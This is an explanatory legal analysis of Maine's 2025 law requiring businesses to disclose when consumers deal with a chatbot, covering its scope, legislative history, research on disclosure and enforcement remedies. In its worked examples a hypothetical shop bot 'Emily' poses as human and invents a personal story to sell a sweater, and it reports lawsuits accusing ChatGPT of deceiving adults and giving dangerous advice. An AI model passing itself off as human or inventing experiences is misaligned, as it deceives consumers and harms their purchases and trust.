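# Maine's 2025 law on disclosing AI chatbots to consumers

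## What does the Maine law require, and of whom?

In June 2025, Maine adopted a law that forbids anyone doing business with a consumer to use a chatbot, or any other computer technology, in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human being. The ban does not apply if the consumer gets a clear and conspicuous notice that they are not dealing with a human.

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) has three subsections, which define its terms, set out the rule, and make a breach a violation of the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act. The law is section 1500-DD of Title 10 of the state's statutes. Lawyers also cite it as Public Law 2025, chapter 294, or by its bill number, LD 1727. State Representative Amy Kuhn, who sponsored the bill, argued in *Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 1727*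 (2025) that people who know they are dealing with a computer "can exercise heightened skepticism" about the information it gives them and the things it sells them.

The Unfair Trade Practices Act, which dates from 1969, is Maine's general consumer protection statute. Its central provision, section 207 of Title 5, outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce without listing them. The Maine Legislature's *Unfair Trade Practices*, the text of the act, directs courts to take guidance from how federal courts and the Federal Trade Commission read the matching federal law. Before 2025, a shop that passed a bot off as a person might well have broken section 207, but somebody would have had to argue that the practice was unfair or deceptive, whereas the 2025 law names it specifically.

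### Who and what the law covers

The rule binds "a person", which section 1500-DD does not define. The Unfair Trade Practices Act defines the term to include natural persons, corporations, trusts, partnerships, associations and any other legal entity. Section 1500-DD borrows only the act's definition of trade and commerce, so applying the act's definition of a person is an inference, but a safe one because breaking the chatbot rule violates the act. Someone selling candles from home therefore has the same duty as a national retailer. The text sets no revenue or staff threshold and exempts no industry.

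Regulated businesses may be able to claim an exemption. The act does not apply to conduct that a government agency or another law has authorized, but a defendant who relies on this exception has to show both that an agency regulates its business and that the specific activity was authorized. An insurer, for example, would need a law, rule or approval that allowed it to run an undisclosed humanlike bot, which is hard to imagine. It is also unclear whether the exception applies to the chatbot rule, because the exception limits "this chapter", meaning chapter 10 of Title 5, and the chatbot rule is in Title 10.

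Section 1500-DD doesn't define "consumer", and neither does the act's list of definitions. The act lets private people sue over things they bought or leased for personal, family or household purposes, and a court could apply the same limit to the disclosure rule. The rule would then not cover a restaurant ordering flour from a wholesaler's chatbot, but the wording doesn't require that reading.

The law defines an artificial intelligence chatbot as any program, app or web interface that "simulates human conversation and interaction" in text or sound. The definition does not require the software to use artificial intelligence, so it also covers a scripted program that picks canned replies by keyword, provided it imitates a conversation.

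The rule covers more than chatbots as the law defines them, because it also includes "any other computer technology". That phrase applies to a video avatar, which uses images as well as words, even if someone disputes that it is a chatbot. Kuhn told the committee that the duty covers "any non-human system" that a consumer might reasonably take for a human. Law firms and consultants read it much the same way. Verrill's *Maine Law Now Requires Limited Disclosures of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a client alert from a firm with offices in Portland and Augusta, includes callbots, voice assistants that hold phone conversations, and warns businesses not to check only the tools they think of as AI. CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law* (2025), a guide for companies, adds pre-recorded messages and soundboard systems, in which a call-center worker plays recorded clips to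 the caller. It treats these as chatbots under the law's definition. But a recording that nobody can answer hardly simulates interaction, so "any other computer technology" looks like the better ground for including it.

The statute takes precedence over the official summary in the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2025). The summary describes a ban on using a chatbot deceptively but omits the statute's phrase "any other computer technology" and its requirement that the notice be clear and conspicuous.

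The law uses the definition of "trade and commerce" in section 206(3) of the Unfair Trade Practices Act, which includes advertising, offering, selling or distributing services, property or any other thing of value, "wherever situate", and any business that directly or indirectly affects the people of Maine. A retailer in Ohio with customers in Portland therefore has to comply. A bot can also be engaged in trade before anyone buys anything, for instance when it answers questions about shoe sizes. The law probably doesn't cover a bot that argues about politics on social media and has nothing to sell.

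### When the law requires a notice

A business must notify consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot only where its use "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing that it is human. A reasonable consumer is an ordinary customer acting sensibly in the circumstances, so the test is not whether the chatbot would fool an unusually gullible person or a software engineer.

The word "may" means that nobody has to prove that a particular customer was misled. The test applies to how a business uses the software, not to the software itself, so the same program could need a notice if a shop calls it Emily but not if the shop calls it OrderBot and gives it a cartoon robot's face.

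The rule applies regardless of intent, although intent matters when the state seeks a civil penalty. Dan Demeritt, who spoke for Maine's health insurers on the bill, assured legislators in *Testimony Neither for Nor Against LD 1727* (2025) that it "would never be the intent of health plans to mislead" customers into thinking a chatbot was human. But an insurer that gave no notice would still be in breach if its chatbot gave that impression by accident.

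Maine's law requires disclosure even if the customer doesn't ask, unlike Utah's general rule. A business can't wait for someone to type "are you a real person?" because by then the customer may already believe the chatbot is human.

Businesses are left to judge what their own customers would believe, and Verrill expects many to skip that judgment and disclose in every case. That seems likely, because a line of text costs almost nothing, while a company might have to argue in court about what a reasonable consumer would have believed.

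The notice must tell consumers that they are not engaging with a human being, but the law leaves almost everything else about it open. The law provides no model wording. "You are chatting with an automated system, not a person" would surely be enough. "Virtual assistant" is more doubtful, since some people have that job title. The law also sets no deadline, though a notice given after the sale would do little for a customer who had already relied on the false impression of dealing with a human. It does not specify whether one notice at the start is enough for a long conversation, or for a customer who returns the next day.

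Verrill fills some of these gaps with advice. For on-screen chats, the firm recommends a written notice in type no smaller than the surrounding text, perhaps in bold or capitals, placed where the customer can see it without scrolling. For outbound calls, it recommends a spoken notice at the start. Verrill bases this advice on how it expects courts to reason, by analogy with the contract rules developed for privacy notices. The advice is sensible, but none of it is in the statute.

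The Legislature was more specific in another law from the same year, on the prices of tickets and short-term lodging. That law (Maine Legislature, 2025) requires sellers to show the total price "more prominently than other pricing information" and exempts those who already comply with a named federal regulation. The chatbot law has no similar provisions. The attorney general can make rules interpreting section 207 of the Unfair Trade Practices Act, which might supply some detail.

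The other large gap concerns vendors. Many shops rent their chatbots from a software company, which may choose the bot's name and host the chat window. The ban applies to a person who "uses" the technology to engage in trade and commerce with a consumer. That most naturally describes the shop, which sells to the consumer. It is uncertain whether it also describes the vendor, whose customer is the shop. Verrill advises businesses to settle with their outside developers who is responsible for compliance, although a contract can only decide which of them bears the cost, not whom the law binds.

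### Three cases

Suppose an online clothing shop has a chat assistant called "Emily", with a photograph of a smiling woman and no notice that it is a chatbot. The assistant counts as a chatbot under the law, and the shop is using it in trade. Whether a reasonable consumer might take Emily for a person is a question of fact, but a human name and face are very strong evidence. The shop is almost certainly in breach. To comply, it must tell customers, clearly and conspicuously, that Emily is not a human being. It can keep the name and photograph, because the law doesn't ban human names or faces. It is unclear how small or how late the notice could be before it no longer met the requirement.

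A pharmacy owes no notice for a telephone menu whose flat, obviously synthetic voice invites callers to say "refills" or "opening hours". The rule applies in principle, because the menu is computer technology used in trade, but no reasonable caller would think a person is speaking. That conclusion depends on judging the voice to be obviously synthetic, so the same menu may start to need a notice if the pharmacy installs a voice that hesitates and chuckles. Daniel Sayre, another state representative, described the bill's target as automated systems that "can not be distinguished from a live person" (*Testimony of Rep. Daniel Sayre in support of LD 1727*, 2025). The enacted test is stricter on businesses than that description, since a voice that an attentive caller could distinguish from a person's may still mislead an ordinary caller.

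The hardest of these cases is the human agent who sends replies drafted by AI. Suppose a bank employee reads each customer's message, reviews a suggested answer, perhaps changes a word, and sends it. The customer correctly believes that a human being is there. On the most natural reading, the bank does not have to give notice. The law's wording also supports this reading, because the only notice it describes is that the consumer is not engaging with a human being, which would be false here.

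This is an inference, though, because the statute doesn't address mixed arrangements, and the employee's role in them can be very small. An employee might approve forty conversations at once without reading them, or the software might send its drafts after ten seconds unless the employee steps in. At some point the customer is engaging with the software rather than the employee, but the statute gives no way to determine where that point is. Handovers are easier to judge. If a person opens the chat and a bot then takes over under the same name, the customer has every reason to think the person is still there, so the business should give notice at the switch.

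### The effective date and the section number

The law took effect on September 24, 2025, though guides to it disagree about the date. The Maine Legislature's *Legislative Digest of Bills and Summaries of Enacted Laws* (2025) gives that date for every non-emergency law of the session, and the House speaker's office gave the same one. The law, chapter 294, belongs to that group, because the Legislature's summaries list a separate date for each emergency law and the summary of chapter 294 has none.

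The other dates look like counting errors. Under Maine's constitution, which FindLaw reproduces, an ordinary act cannot take effect until 90 days after the recess of the session that passed it. The session ended on June 25, so the ninetieth day was September 23, the date given in CompliancePoint's guide and in *Inside the rotunda* (2025), a guide from the business newspaper Mainebiz. The Legislature evidently waits for the ninetieth day to pass, since laws from a session that closed on March 21 of that year took effect on June 20, the ninety-first day.

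Recording Law's *Maine AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026) and ungovr's *Maine*, both online guides to state law, incorrectly give the effective date as September 16. The error may come from counting 90 days from June 18, which was the House's second-to-last sitting according to the Maine Legislature's *Journal and Legislative Record* (2025), instead of from the final sitting.

The section number has caused confusion too. Chapter 294 first placed the chatbot rule at section 1500-Y, in chapter 239 of Title 10, but another 2025 law had the same number. That other law is now section 1500-HH, as the Maine Legislature's *Payment by cash* (2025) shows. Under the Maine Legislature's *Administrative changes and corrections*, the revisor of statutes, who maintains the code, can fix such clashes without a new vote but may not change a law's meaning in doing so. The revisor moved the chatbot rule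 to section 1500-DD, in chapter 241. Under the Maine Legislature's *Report and publication*, such changes take effect on October 1 unless the revisor's report specifies another date, so the rule was probably in force as section 1500-Y for only a week. A memo or contract that cites the chatbot rule as section 1500-Y refers to the same law.

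## How did the bill become law, and what was said for and against it?

LD 1727 was first referred to committee on April 17, 2025, and the governor signed it eight weeks later, on June 12. The hearing record lists no testimony against it. The health insurers' association came closest to objecting when it called AI legislation premature, but it took no side on the bill.

### From referral to signature

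Kuhn, a Democrat from Falmouth, was in her second term in the Maine House and was House chair of the Judiciary Committee. BillTrack50's page for the bill, *An Act to Ensure Transparency in Consumer Transactions Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists five cosponsors: four Democrats (Senator Anne Carney and Representatives Adam Lee, Eleanor Sato and Daniel Sayre) and one Republican (Representative Jennifer Poirier).

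The bill reached the House with a suggestion that it go to the committee on housing and economic development. Representative Gere of Kennebunkport moved to send it instead to the Committee on Health Coverage, Insurance and Financial Services, and both chambers agreed the same day, according to LegiScan's page on the act (2025). That committee was an odd choice for a bill about chatbots in every kind of business, which may explain why the only industry group to testify represents health insurers.

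The committee heard the bill on April 30. On May 8, at the end of a single work session, it voted to recommend passing the bill with an amendment. Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers* reported that the vote was unanimous.

The committee sent its report to the full Legislature on June 6. On June 9 the House put the bill on its consent calendar, a list of bills with unanimous committee support that pass without debate unless a member objects. A bill normally stays on that calendar for two days, but the House suspended its rules and completed both stages that day. The Senate also suspended its rules on June 9 to give the bill its second reading. Both chambers held their final votes, on enactment, on June 10. LegiScan records no roll call at any stage, so there is no list of who voted for the bill.

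The unanimous committee vote and the bill's place on the consent calendar suggest that legislators widely agreed on LD 1727, though a bill can also pass this way because few people think it worth arguing about. LegiScan labels it a "Moderate Partisan Bill", but only because five of its six sponsors were Democrats, which is weaker evidence of how legislators saw it.

The Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2025), an estimate of the amended bill's cost to the state, predicted a "minimal number of new cases" in the courts and no need for extra money to handle them. Governor Janet Mills signed the bill on June 12. The same month, she signed another of Kuhn's AI bills, LD 1944, which extended the state's "revenge porn" law to AI-generated images (Maine House Democrats, *Governor signs Kuhn legislation to protect Mainers from deceptive artificial intelligence*).

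### What the amendment left alone

The legislative history shows that both chambers adopted Committee Amendment "A" (H-544) on June 9, but it does not describe the amendment's contents. Kuhn described the bill in testimony on April 30, before the committee amended it. By her account, the bill already required a clear and conspicuous notice where a consumer might reasonably take a bot for a person, covered non-human systems other than chatbots, and made a breach a violation of the Unfair Trade Practices Act.

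The enacted law contains all of that, so the amendment didn't add the main rule or its link to the act. It may have changed the wording or removed something Kuhn didn't mention.

The press release on the committee vote described the bill "as amended" as requiring companies that use these systems to add a disclosure, and omitted the condition that a consumer might be misled. That condition was in Kuhn's account in April and is in the final statute, so the release probably simplified the bill.

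### Kuhn's case for the bill

FastDemocracy's page on the act (2025) lists four pieces of testimony for the April 30 hearing, two of them under Sayre's name. The three witnesses listed are the sponsor, a cosponsor, and Dan Demeritt of the Maine Association of Health Plans. No retailer, chatbot company, consumer group or state agency is listed. Others may have spoken without filing anything, but on this record the committee heard very little from the businesses that would have to comply or the consumers the bill was meant to protect.

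Kuhn began with the design of chatbots, telling the committee that businesses in retail, health care and finance were using bots that could provoke emotional responses and create an illusion of empathy. She cited Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, and a *Psychology Today* article on the universal human habit of attributing feelings and thoughts to things that have none. She quoted its warning that chatbots built with humanlike features "can dupe us into overtrusting them".

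This is a good reason to worry about humanlike bots, but it only partly supports a disclosure law. If the habit is universal, some people will still attribute feelings to a bot after reading that it is a bot. Character.AI's users go there to talk to bots, and by Kuhn's own account such bots can still stir their emotions.

Kuhn's second argument was that bots can subtly steer people to keep talking or to buy things. She cited a Reuters report that chatbots had helped drive a 4% rise in US online sales over the 2024 holiday season, compared with a year earlier, though her footnote cites the *Psychology Today* article again, not Reuters. The 4% is the growth in all online sales, and Kuhn didn't say how much of it came from chatbots or whether shoppers knew they were talking to one. A chatbot could also raise sales without deceiving anyone, for example by helping people find the right size of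 boot.

She then said that the drive-through chatbot at the fast food chain Wendy's collected customers' words, along with their gender, age, weight, height and other characteristics, to tailor later conversations with them. The data collection is troubling, but LD 1727 doesn't regulate it. A restaurant could comply with the law by posting a sign saying that a computer takes the orders, and go on collecting the same data.

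Kuhn saw the greatest danger in bots that replace licensed professionals, such as doctors or financial advisers. She gave the example of people who rely on chatbots for therapy, which she said had led to violence and self-harm. The notice could matter a great deal to a patient who believes a trained human is reading their messages, because they may well take advice they would question from a program. But many people who use a chatbot for mental health support chose it knowing what it is, and the harm comes from its replies or from what it fails to detect.

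So her examples include problems the bill could not solve. The narrower argument holds up better: people are entitled to know what they are dealing with, and a business loses nothing it has a right to keep by telling them. Kuhn stressed that the bill did not ban any use of AI. She also linked the bill to trust in Maine's small businesses, where customers often expect to deal with a person.

### Whether to wait for the task force

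The only real disagreement at the hearing was about timing. On December 20, 2024, Mills had created a task force to study what AI would mean for the state, with a report due the following October. Demeritt told the committee that it was premature to pass AI legislation while the task force was still working, since its findings might show a need for other laws or regulations. He added that the task force had set up a small group on health care and would devote its June 4 meeting to the subject.

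Demeritt testified neither for nor against the bill. He didn't ask for an exemption or a change of wording, and said his association might write to the committee again after the hearing. He gave an assurance about health plans' intentions that covered phone menus as well as chatbots, but he didn't rebut the case for the bill with it, because the rule applies regardless of intent.

Sayre, who sat on the task force, had expected somebody to ask for a delay, and he argued against waiting for the task force's advice. He said it had a broad remit and little time, and was mainly concerned with the economy and the workforce. He thought it "highly likely" to identify the problem of bots that don't disclose what they are, and to recommend action, but said it would not be able to write legislation as specific as the bill already before the committee.

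He also vouched for Kuhn's expertise, saying they served together on two national groups of state legislators working on AI policy and had both recently spoken at a Yale summit on state AI laws. This background is some reason to think she knew what other states had tried, though the account comes from a cosponsor.

The Maine AI Task Force (2025) completed a full draft of its report on October 22, two days before the meeting where it was due to settle the text. The draft recommends early action "where harmful AI uses are apparent, responses are clear, and protections are lacking", and lists consumer protection, elections, deepfakes and the state's own cybersecurity as the four areas for it. It advises that AI output should not mislead, manipulate or harm people, particularly in commerce, finance and health care, and cites LD 1727 as work that the Legislature had already begun.

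Sayre's prediction came true, but this was likely from the start because the governor's order had told the task force to look at protections such as "mandating disclosure around AI utilization". By October the law was already in force, so the task force could point to it. The report doesn't show what the task force would have recommended if the committee had waited.

His other prediction is more useful, and it proved correct. The draft covers consumer protection in one short paragraph and proposes no statutory language. The final report seems to have been no more specific. *Task Force Releases Report on Artificial Intelligence in Maine*, from the Office of Governor Janet Mills, counted 34 recommendations in it and summarized the relevant part as advice to explore protections for consumers, children and creative industries.

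The health care work also gave no reason to hold the bill back. The draft's health recommendations cover rural innovation, staff training, the approval of new AI tools and better technology for small providers, and none of them conflicts with telling a health plan's customers that they are talking to a machine.

Demeritt's general worry about haste is stronger. In its advice on business regulation, the Maine AI Task Force favored "long implementation timelines, and robust stakeholder engagement". LD 1727 had three listed witnesses and took effect 104 days after Mills signed it. More witnesses might have pressed the committee on software vendors and AI-drafted replies, two matters the statute leaves unclear.

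The testimony also does not include the most obvious argument against the bill, that the Unfair Trade Practices Act already made it unnecessary. In its draft, the task force accepts that existing law often covers unlawful behavior regardless of the technology behind it. But it also suggests that the state find ways to confirm to courts how existing laws apply to AI, and LD 1727 does much the same for one practice.

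### Does a notice make people more skeptical?

Researchers have tested the empirical part of Kuhn's claim that informed consumers can be more skeptical. The best-known experiment is in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), in which Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80%.

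A notice can evidently change what people do, but it is unclear whether it made these customers better judges of the offer. They were curt with the disclosed bot and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same bot had done as well as good salespeople when customers didn't know it was a bot. That looks more like a dislike of machines than careful scrutiny of a sales pitch. Some customers who hung up may have avoided a bad purchase, and others may have missed one they would have been glad of.

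The reaction was also weaker among customers who had experience with AI. Far more people have such experience now than in 2019, so a similar notice would probably put off fewer customers today.

A later experiment gives less support to Kuhn. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message arguing for a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

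The result is evidence against the idea that people automatically discount a message once they know it comes from a computer, though participants in this study read a short policy argument rather than talking to a sales bot, and nobody was asked to spend money. Kuhn claimed only that people "can" be more skeptical, which is compatible with both experiments. In its draft, the task force warned that laws would not keep residents safe unless people also learned more about AI.

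In the sales experiment, the company lost fewer sales when disclosure came later. Maine's law sets no deadline for the notice, so a business that cares mainly about sales has a reason to give it as late as it thinks a court would accept.

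## How is the law enforced, and what can a violation cost?

A breach of the chatbot law is a violation of the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act. The attorney general and consumers have to use that act's remedies because the chatbot law has no penalties or procedures of its own. A court doesn't need proof that anyone meant to deceive or lost money to order a business to add a notice. A civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation requires proof of intent, and a customer who sues has to show a loss.

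Maine often ties its consumer laws to the Unfair Trade Practices Act. State of Maine's *The Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act* (2004), a chapter of an older consumer law guide, lists 29 examples, including laws on pawnshops, pyramid sales and hearing aid dealers. Some of these laws make a breach only prima facie evidence of an unfair trade practice, which proves the point unless the business rebuts it. Others go further and make the breach itself a violation, as the chatbot law does. The chatbot law's wording closely matches that of Maine's charitable solicitations law, and the Maine Supreme Judicial Court treated a breach of that law as a "per se violation" of the act in *Tungate v. MacLean-Stevens Studios, Inc* (1998).

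The act's remedies apply to practices that section 207 makes unlawful, but the chatbot law refers to the act as a whole without mentioning section 207. A defendant could argue that the remedies therefore don't apply, but a court is unlikely to agree, because the chatbot law's reference to the act would then have almost no effect.

### From investigation to injunction

The attorney general can investigate before suing. Under section 211 of the act, the office can examine a business's records and question people under oath, after at least 10 days' notice. The notice must identify the suspected violation and describe the documents the office is demanding. In a chatbot case, these would probably include chat logs, the instructions the business gave the software, and its contract with the vendor. The business can ask a court to narrow the demand or set it aside. Anyone who fails to appear, or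 who hides or destroys records to avoid complying, risks a civil penalty of up to $5,000.

The attorney general must also notify a business at least 10 days before suing and offer it a chance to discuss the case. The office can skip this step if it files sworn statements showing immediate and irreparable harm to consumers. Missing the notice doesn't necessarily end a case. In *State v. Price-Rite Fuel, Inc* (2011), the state sued, without notice, a heating oil company that had taken prepayments and then failed to deliver. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court excused the omission because the state filed suitable sworn statements 20 days later, before the company had objected. A shop's failure to disclose a chatbot would rarely cause immediate and irreparable harm, so most businesses should get their 10 days, which is plenty of time to add a disclosure to a chat window.

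Many cases could end without a lawsuit, because section 210 lets the attorney general accept a written promise to stop, which the act calls an assurance of discontinuance. The business may also agree to pay the cost of the investigation or to refund customers. The assurance is filed with the Superior Court in Kennebec County, and the attorney general can reopen the matter later. Breaking the promise is prima facie evidence of an unlawful practice in any later case.

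If the attorney general sues, the main remedy under section 209 is an injunction, a court order to stop the practice. To get one, the state would need to prove only that the business broke the disclosure rule.

Courts have wide discretion over what an injunction requires. In *State of Maine v. Frederic D. Weinschenk et al* (2005), the Maine Supreme Judicial Court considered a builder who had sold badly made houses while misrepresenting their quality. It upheld an order that he hire an engineer to check his plans and send his advertisements and contracts to the attorney general for review. A judge could similarly order a shop to submit its chatbot's opening message for approval. Each violation of an injunction can cost up to $10,000, and a business that loses may also have to pay for the state's investigation and lawsuit.

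The state can also ask the court to return money to customers (restitution), but only to those with an "ascertainable loss". In the builder's case, the trial court ordered $221,256 in restitution for nine homeowners. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court excluded five of them because they had bought their houses from earlier owners. Those five hadn't relied on anything the builder said, and may have paid less because of the defects.

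### Why a penalty is harder to win

Section 209 allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each intentional violation. To obtain one, the attorney general must prove that the conduct "was intentional and was unfair or deceptive notwithstanding any other statute" that declares a breach an unfair trade practice. The chatbot law is in substance such a statute, so breaking it is enough for an injunction but not, by itself, for a penalty.

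The Legislature added this safeguard in 1989, while it was creating the penalty. The bill as first printed, the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Impose Civil Penalties for Intentional Violations* (1989), set a maximum penalty of $10,000 for any intentional violation of section 207. The enacted version, in the Maine Legislature's *Laws of the State of Maine* (1989), includes the burden of proof. The bill's only amendment came from a committee, according to the Maine State Law and Legislative Reference Library's *An Act to Impose Civil Penalties for Intentional Violations*, a record of its passage. So legislators appear to have deliberately decided that violating another statute should not automatically lead to a penalty.

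To prove deception, the attorney general would have to show somewhat more than the chatbot law requires. Under the test the court used in the builder's case, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it concerns something likely to affect what they do. The chatbot law's test is only whether the bot "may" mislead, and the law does not mention materiality.

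To prove materiality, the state would need to show that customers cared whether they were dealing with a person. The sales-call experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues is useful evidence, since customers bought far less when the bot said at the start that it was a bot. But materiality depends on what the bot was doing. A customer who asks when the shop closes probably doesn't care whether a person or a bot answers, as long as the answer is right.

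In the 1998 decision, the Maine Supreme Judicial Court applied this test to a school photographer who paid schools a 20% commission on sales without telling parents. The court found no deception because the secret commission did not lead parents to buy photographs they would otherwise have refused.

The state could try to prove unfairness instead, but that would usually be harder. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In the same case, the court held that a price difference as small as $1.25 was insubstantial. Failing to disclose a bot that sells ordinary goods at ordinary prices may cause no financial injury.

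The other requirement is intent. The heating oil case is the best guide to what would satisfy a court. Maine required dealers to secure their customers' prepayments, and Nicholas Curro, the chief executive, knew that his companies hadn't done so. He still signed a statement that they were "totally in compliance" and went on selling. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court upheld a penalty against Curro personally. In a chatbot case, similar evidence might be an email in which a manager acknowledges the disclosure rule and decides to ignore it, or an instruction for the bot to insist that it is human.

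It's less clear what would happen to a shop owner who deliberately named the bot Emily but had never heard of the law. The statute requires intentional conduct, and choosing a human name is intentional. But Curro knew the legal requirement and knew his companies were violating it, so his case doesn't settle whether someone without that knowledge can be penalized.

The act also doesn't specify how to count violations. The $10,000 maximum could apply to each customer, each conversation or the whole practice. In the heating oil case, the companies had to repay $398,785 on behalf of 313 consumers and pay a $250,000 penalty. The court suspended all but $25,000 of the penalty on condition that they made the repayments within five years. The full penalty was far below $10,000 per customer, but it doesn't show how the court counted violations.

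CompliancePoint's guide gives a much lower maximum, "penalties up to $1,000", but that figure appears in neither the chatbot law nor the Unfair Trade Practices Act. The guide may have left out a zero. The higher figure also appears in *Consumer Protection Enforcement, Ballot Power, and Private Equity*, the law firm Kelley Drye's account of a webinar with Maine's attorney general, Aaron Frey, and the head of his consumer protection division.

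### When a customer sues

Section 213 lets consumers sue if they bought or leased something primarily for personal, family or household use and lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. They can ask for damages, restitution or an injunction. State of Maine adds that they can use small claims court and have six years to sue, a deadline that does not apply to the state.

At least 30 days before suing for damages, the customer must send the business a written demand describing the practice and the injury. The State of Maine's *Guide to the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act* includes a sample letter. The business can respond with a settlement offer. If the customer rejects it and then wins no more than that amount in court, the business doesn't have to pay the customer's legal fees or costs from after the offer.

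Otherwise, a customer who wins is entitled to reasonable attorney's fees "irrespective of the amount in controversy". A business can therefore owe far more in fees than the customer lost. The 2004 guide cites a case in which a court awarded more than $18,000 in fees in a dispute over a $610 down payment on furniture.

But the customer must first prove a loss, which is hard for someone who received what they paid for. The closest Maine decision is the Supreme Judicial Court's *John Sweet II v. Carl E. Breivogel et al* (2019). John Sweet built a timber-frame house for the Breivogels without the written contract that Maine law required. They thought they had asked for a finished house costing no more than $275,000, but they paid about $601,000. The missing contract counted as a violation of the Unfair Trade Practices Act, but the trial court found a loss of only $640.77, the amount Sweet had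 overcharged them for tiling.

The Breivogels appealed for more and lost. They had received a completed house worth nearly everything they had paid, and couldn't identify a loss caused by the lack of a written contract. But the court upheld an award of $30,000 in attorney's fees, which it called "a substantial penalty for his serious violations".

Someone who buys from an undisclosed chatbot has much the same problem. If an ordinary pair of boots costs $90 and arrives as described, the buyer has $90 worth of boots whether a person or a program sold them. Being fooled is annoying, but it isn't a loss of money or property. If the buyer said they would never have bought the boots from a bot, that would help to show that the deception mattered, but on the reasoning in the Breivogels' case it wouldn't show that the boots were worth less than the price.

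The argument is much stronger when human attention is part of what the customer is buying. Someone who pays $100 for an hour with a human counselor and gets a chatbot has not received what they paid for, even if the chatbot gives decent advice. Kuhn's worry about bots standing in for licensed professionals therefore fits the private remedy better than her retail examples do.

If the attorney general wins a permanent injunction, customers who later sue can use it as prima facie evidence that the business used an unfair or deceptive practice, though each would still need to prove a loss. A business can't avoid these suits through its terms of service, because section 214 voids any consumer's waiver of the act.

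### Three sales at $60

Suppose the clothing shop's assistant, Emily, sells a $60 wool sweater to each of three customers, and the shop never discloses that Emily is a bot. The first two customers are happy with their sweaters, which are worth what they paid. The third asks whether the sweater shrinks. Emily replies that she has had hers for a year and washes it every week. That customer's sweater shrinks in its first wash and becomes worthless.

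| Remedy | What the state or buyer must prove | What it could cost the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injunction for the state | Emily might pass for a person, and the shop gave no clear notice | No fixed sum, but possibly the state's costs |
| Restitution through the state | A customer's ascertainable loss from the practice | Probably $60, for the third customer |
| Civil penalty to the state | Intentional conduct that was unfair or deceptive | Up to $10,000 if the practice is one violation, or $30,000 if each sale is |
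| Private suit by the third customer | A household purchase, and a loss resulting from the violation | $60 plus reasonable attorney's fees |

The third customer can connect the loss to the missing notice, because anyone who knew that Emily was software would know that she had never washed a sweater. The false story would probably also be deceptive on its own. The first two customers have no obvious loss, so they would probably recover nothing.

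The state's chance of winning a penalty depends on what the shop knew. The case for intent is strong if the owner set up the software to invent personal experiences and present itself as an employee, but much weaker if the owner installed a vendor's product without looking at its settings.

The shop's cheapest response to the third customer's demand letter is to offer her the $60 straight away. If she refuses and a court later awards her $60, she can't recover the legal fees she incurred after the offer, so few lawyers would take her case.

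### Regulated businesses and new rules

The exemption for conduct that a regulator has authorized is unlikely to protect many chatbots. A builder argued in 2005 that it covered him because other laws already regulated his industry. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court rejected the argument because none of the transactions in dispute was separately regulated. In 2007 the Legislature began requiring specific authorization, which makes the exemption even harder to use.

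If the attorney general made rules to fill gaps in the chatbot law, they would have to be consistent with federal decisions on unfair and deceptive practices. Breaking one of these rules would be prima facie evidence of an unlawful practice. By 2004, the attorney general's office had issued rules on new car sales, home heating oil and arbitration over defective cars.

### Enforcement so far

It is unclear whether the attorney general has taken any action or issued any rule or guidance under the chatbot law. In its account of the webinar, Kelley Drye named several recent consumer protection measures, including one on cryptocurrency kiosks, but did not mention the chatbot law. That omission is weak evidence of inaction, since the office's investigative demands are confidential and the webinar covered many subjects.

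The law will probably lead to few cases. According to Kelley Drye, consumer complaints are one of the main things that prompt the office to act, and people who mistake a bot for a person usually don't know they have anything to complain about. Those who find out may have lost no money. The bill's fiscal note also forecast very few new lawsuits. The office could look for violations itself, such as by opening chats with Maine retailers and asking whether a person is there.

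Eight states, not including Maine, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on October 14, 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated their cases and used the same counsel but filed separately (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California sued the company on November 16 (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026) reported another suit the next day.

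The October suits rely on the states' consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of harming children and deceiving adults. Maine could bring similar claims under section 207, but the chatbot law would add little to them. Iowa's complaint, for example, concerns dangerous medical advice and false compassion, which can harm people even if they know ChatGPT is a chatbot.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

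In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. The order does not itself repeal or suspend Maine's law. The federal government would need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling to block it.

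The order singles out state laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Maine's law requires only a short factual disclosure, and only where silence might mislead a customer. Courts have generally given states more leeway to require factual statements that prevent commercial deception, so the law would be difficult to challenge on First Amendment grounds.

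An act of Congress could go further. If it overrode state laws on AI but not general consumer protection laws, Maine might lose section 1500-DD but keep section 207. The state could still sue a business for passing a bot off as a person, but it would have to prove that the practice was unfair or deceptive even to get an injunction. It might also still be able to apply section 1500-DD to simple scripted programs, if the federal definition of AI left them out.

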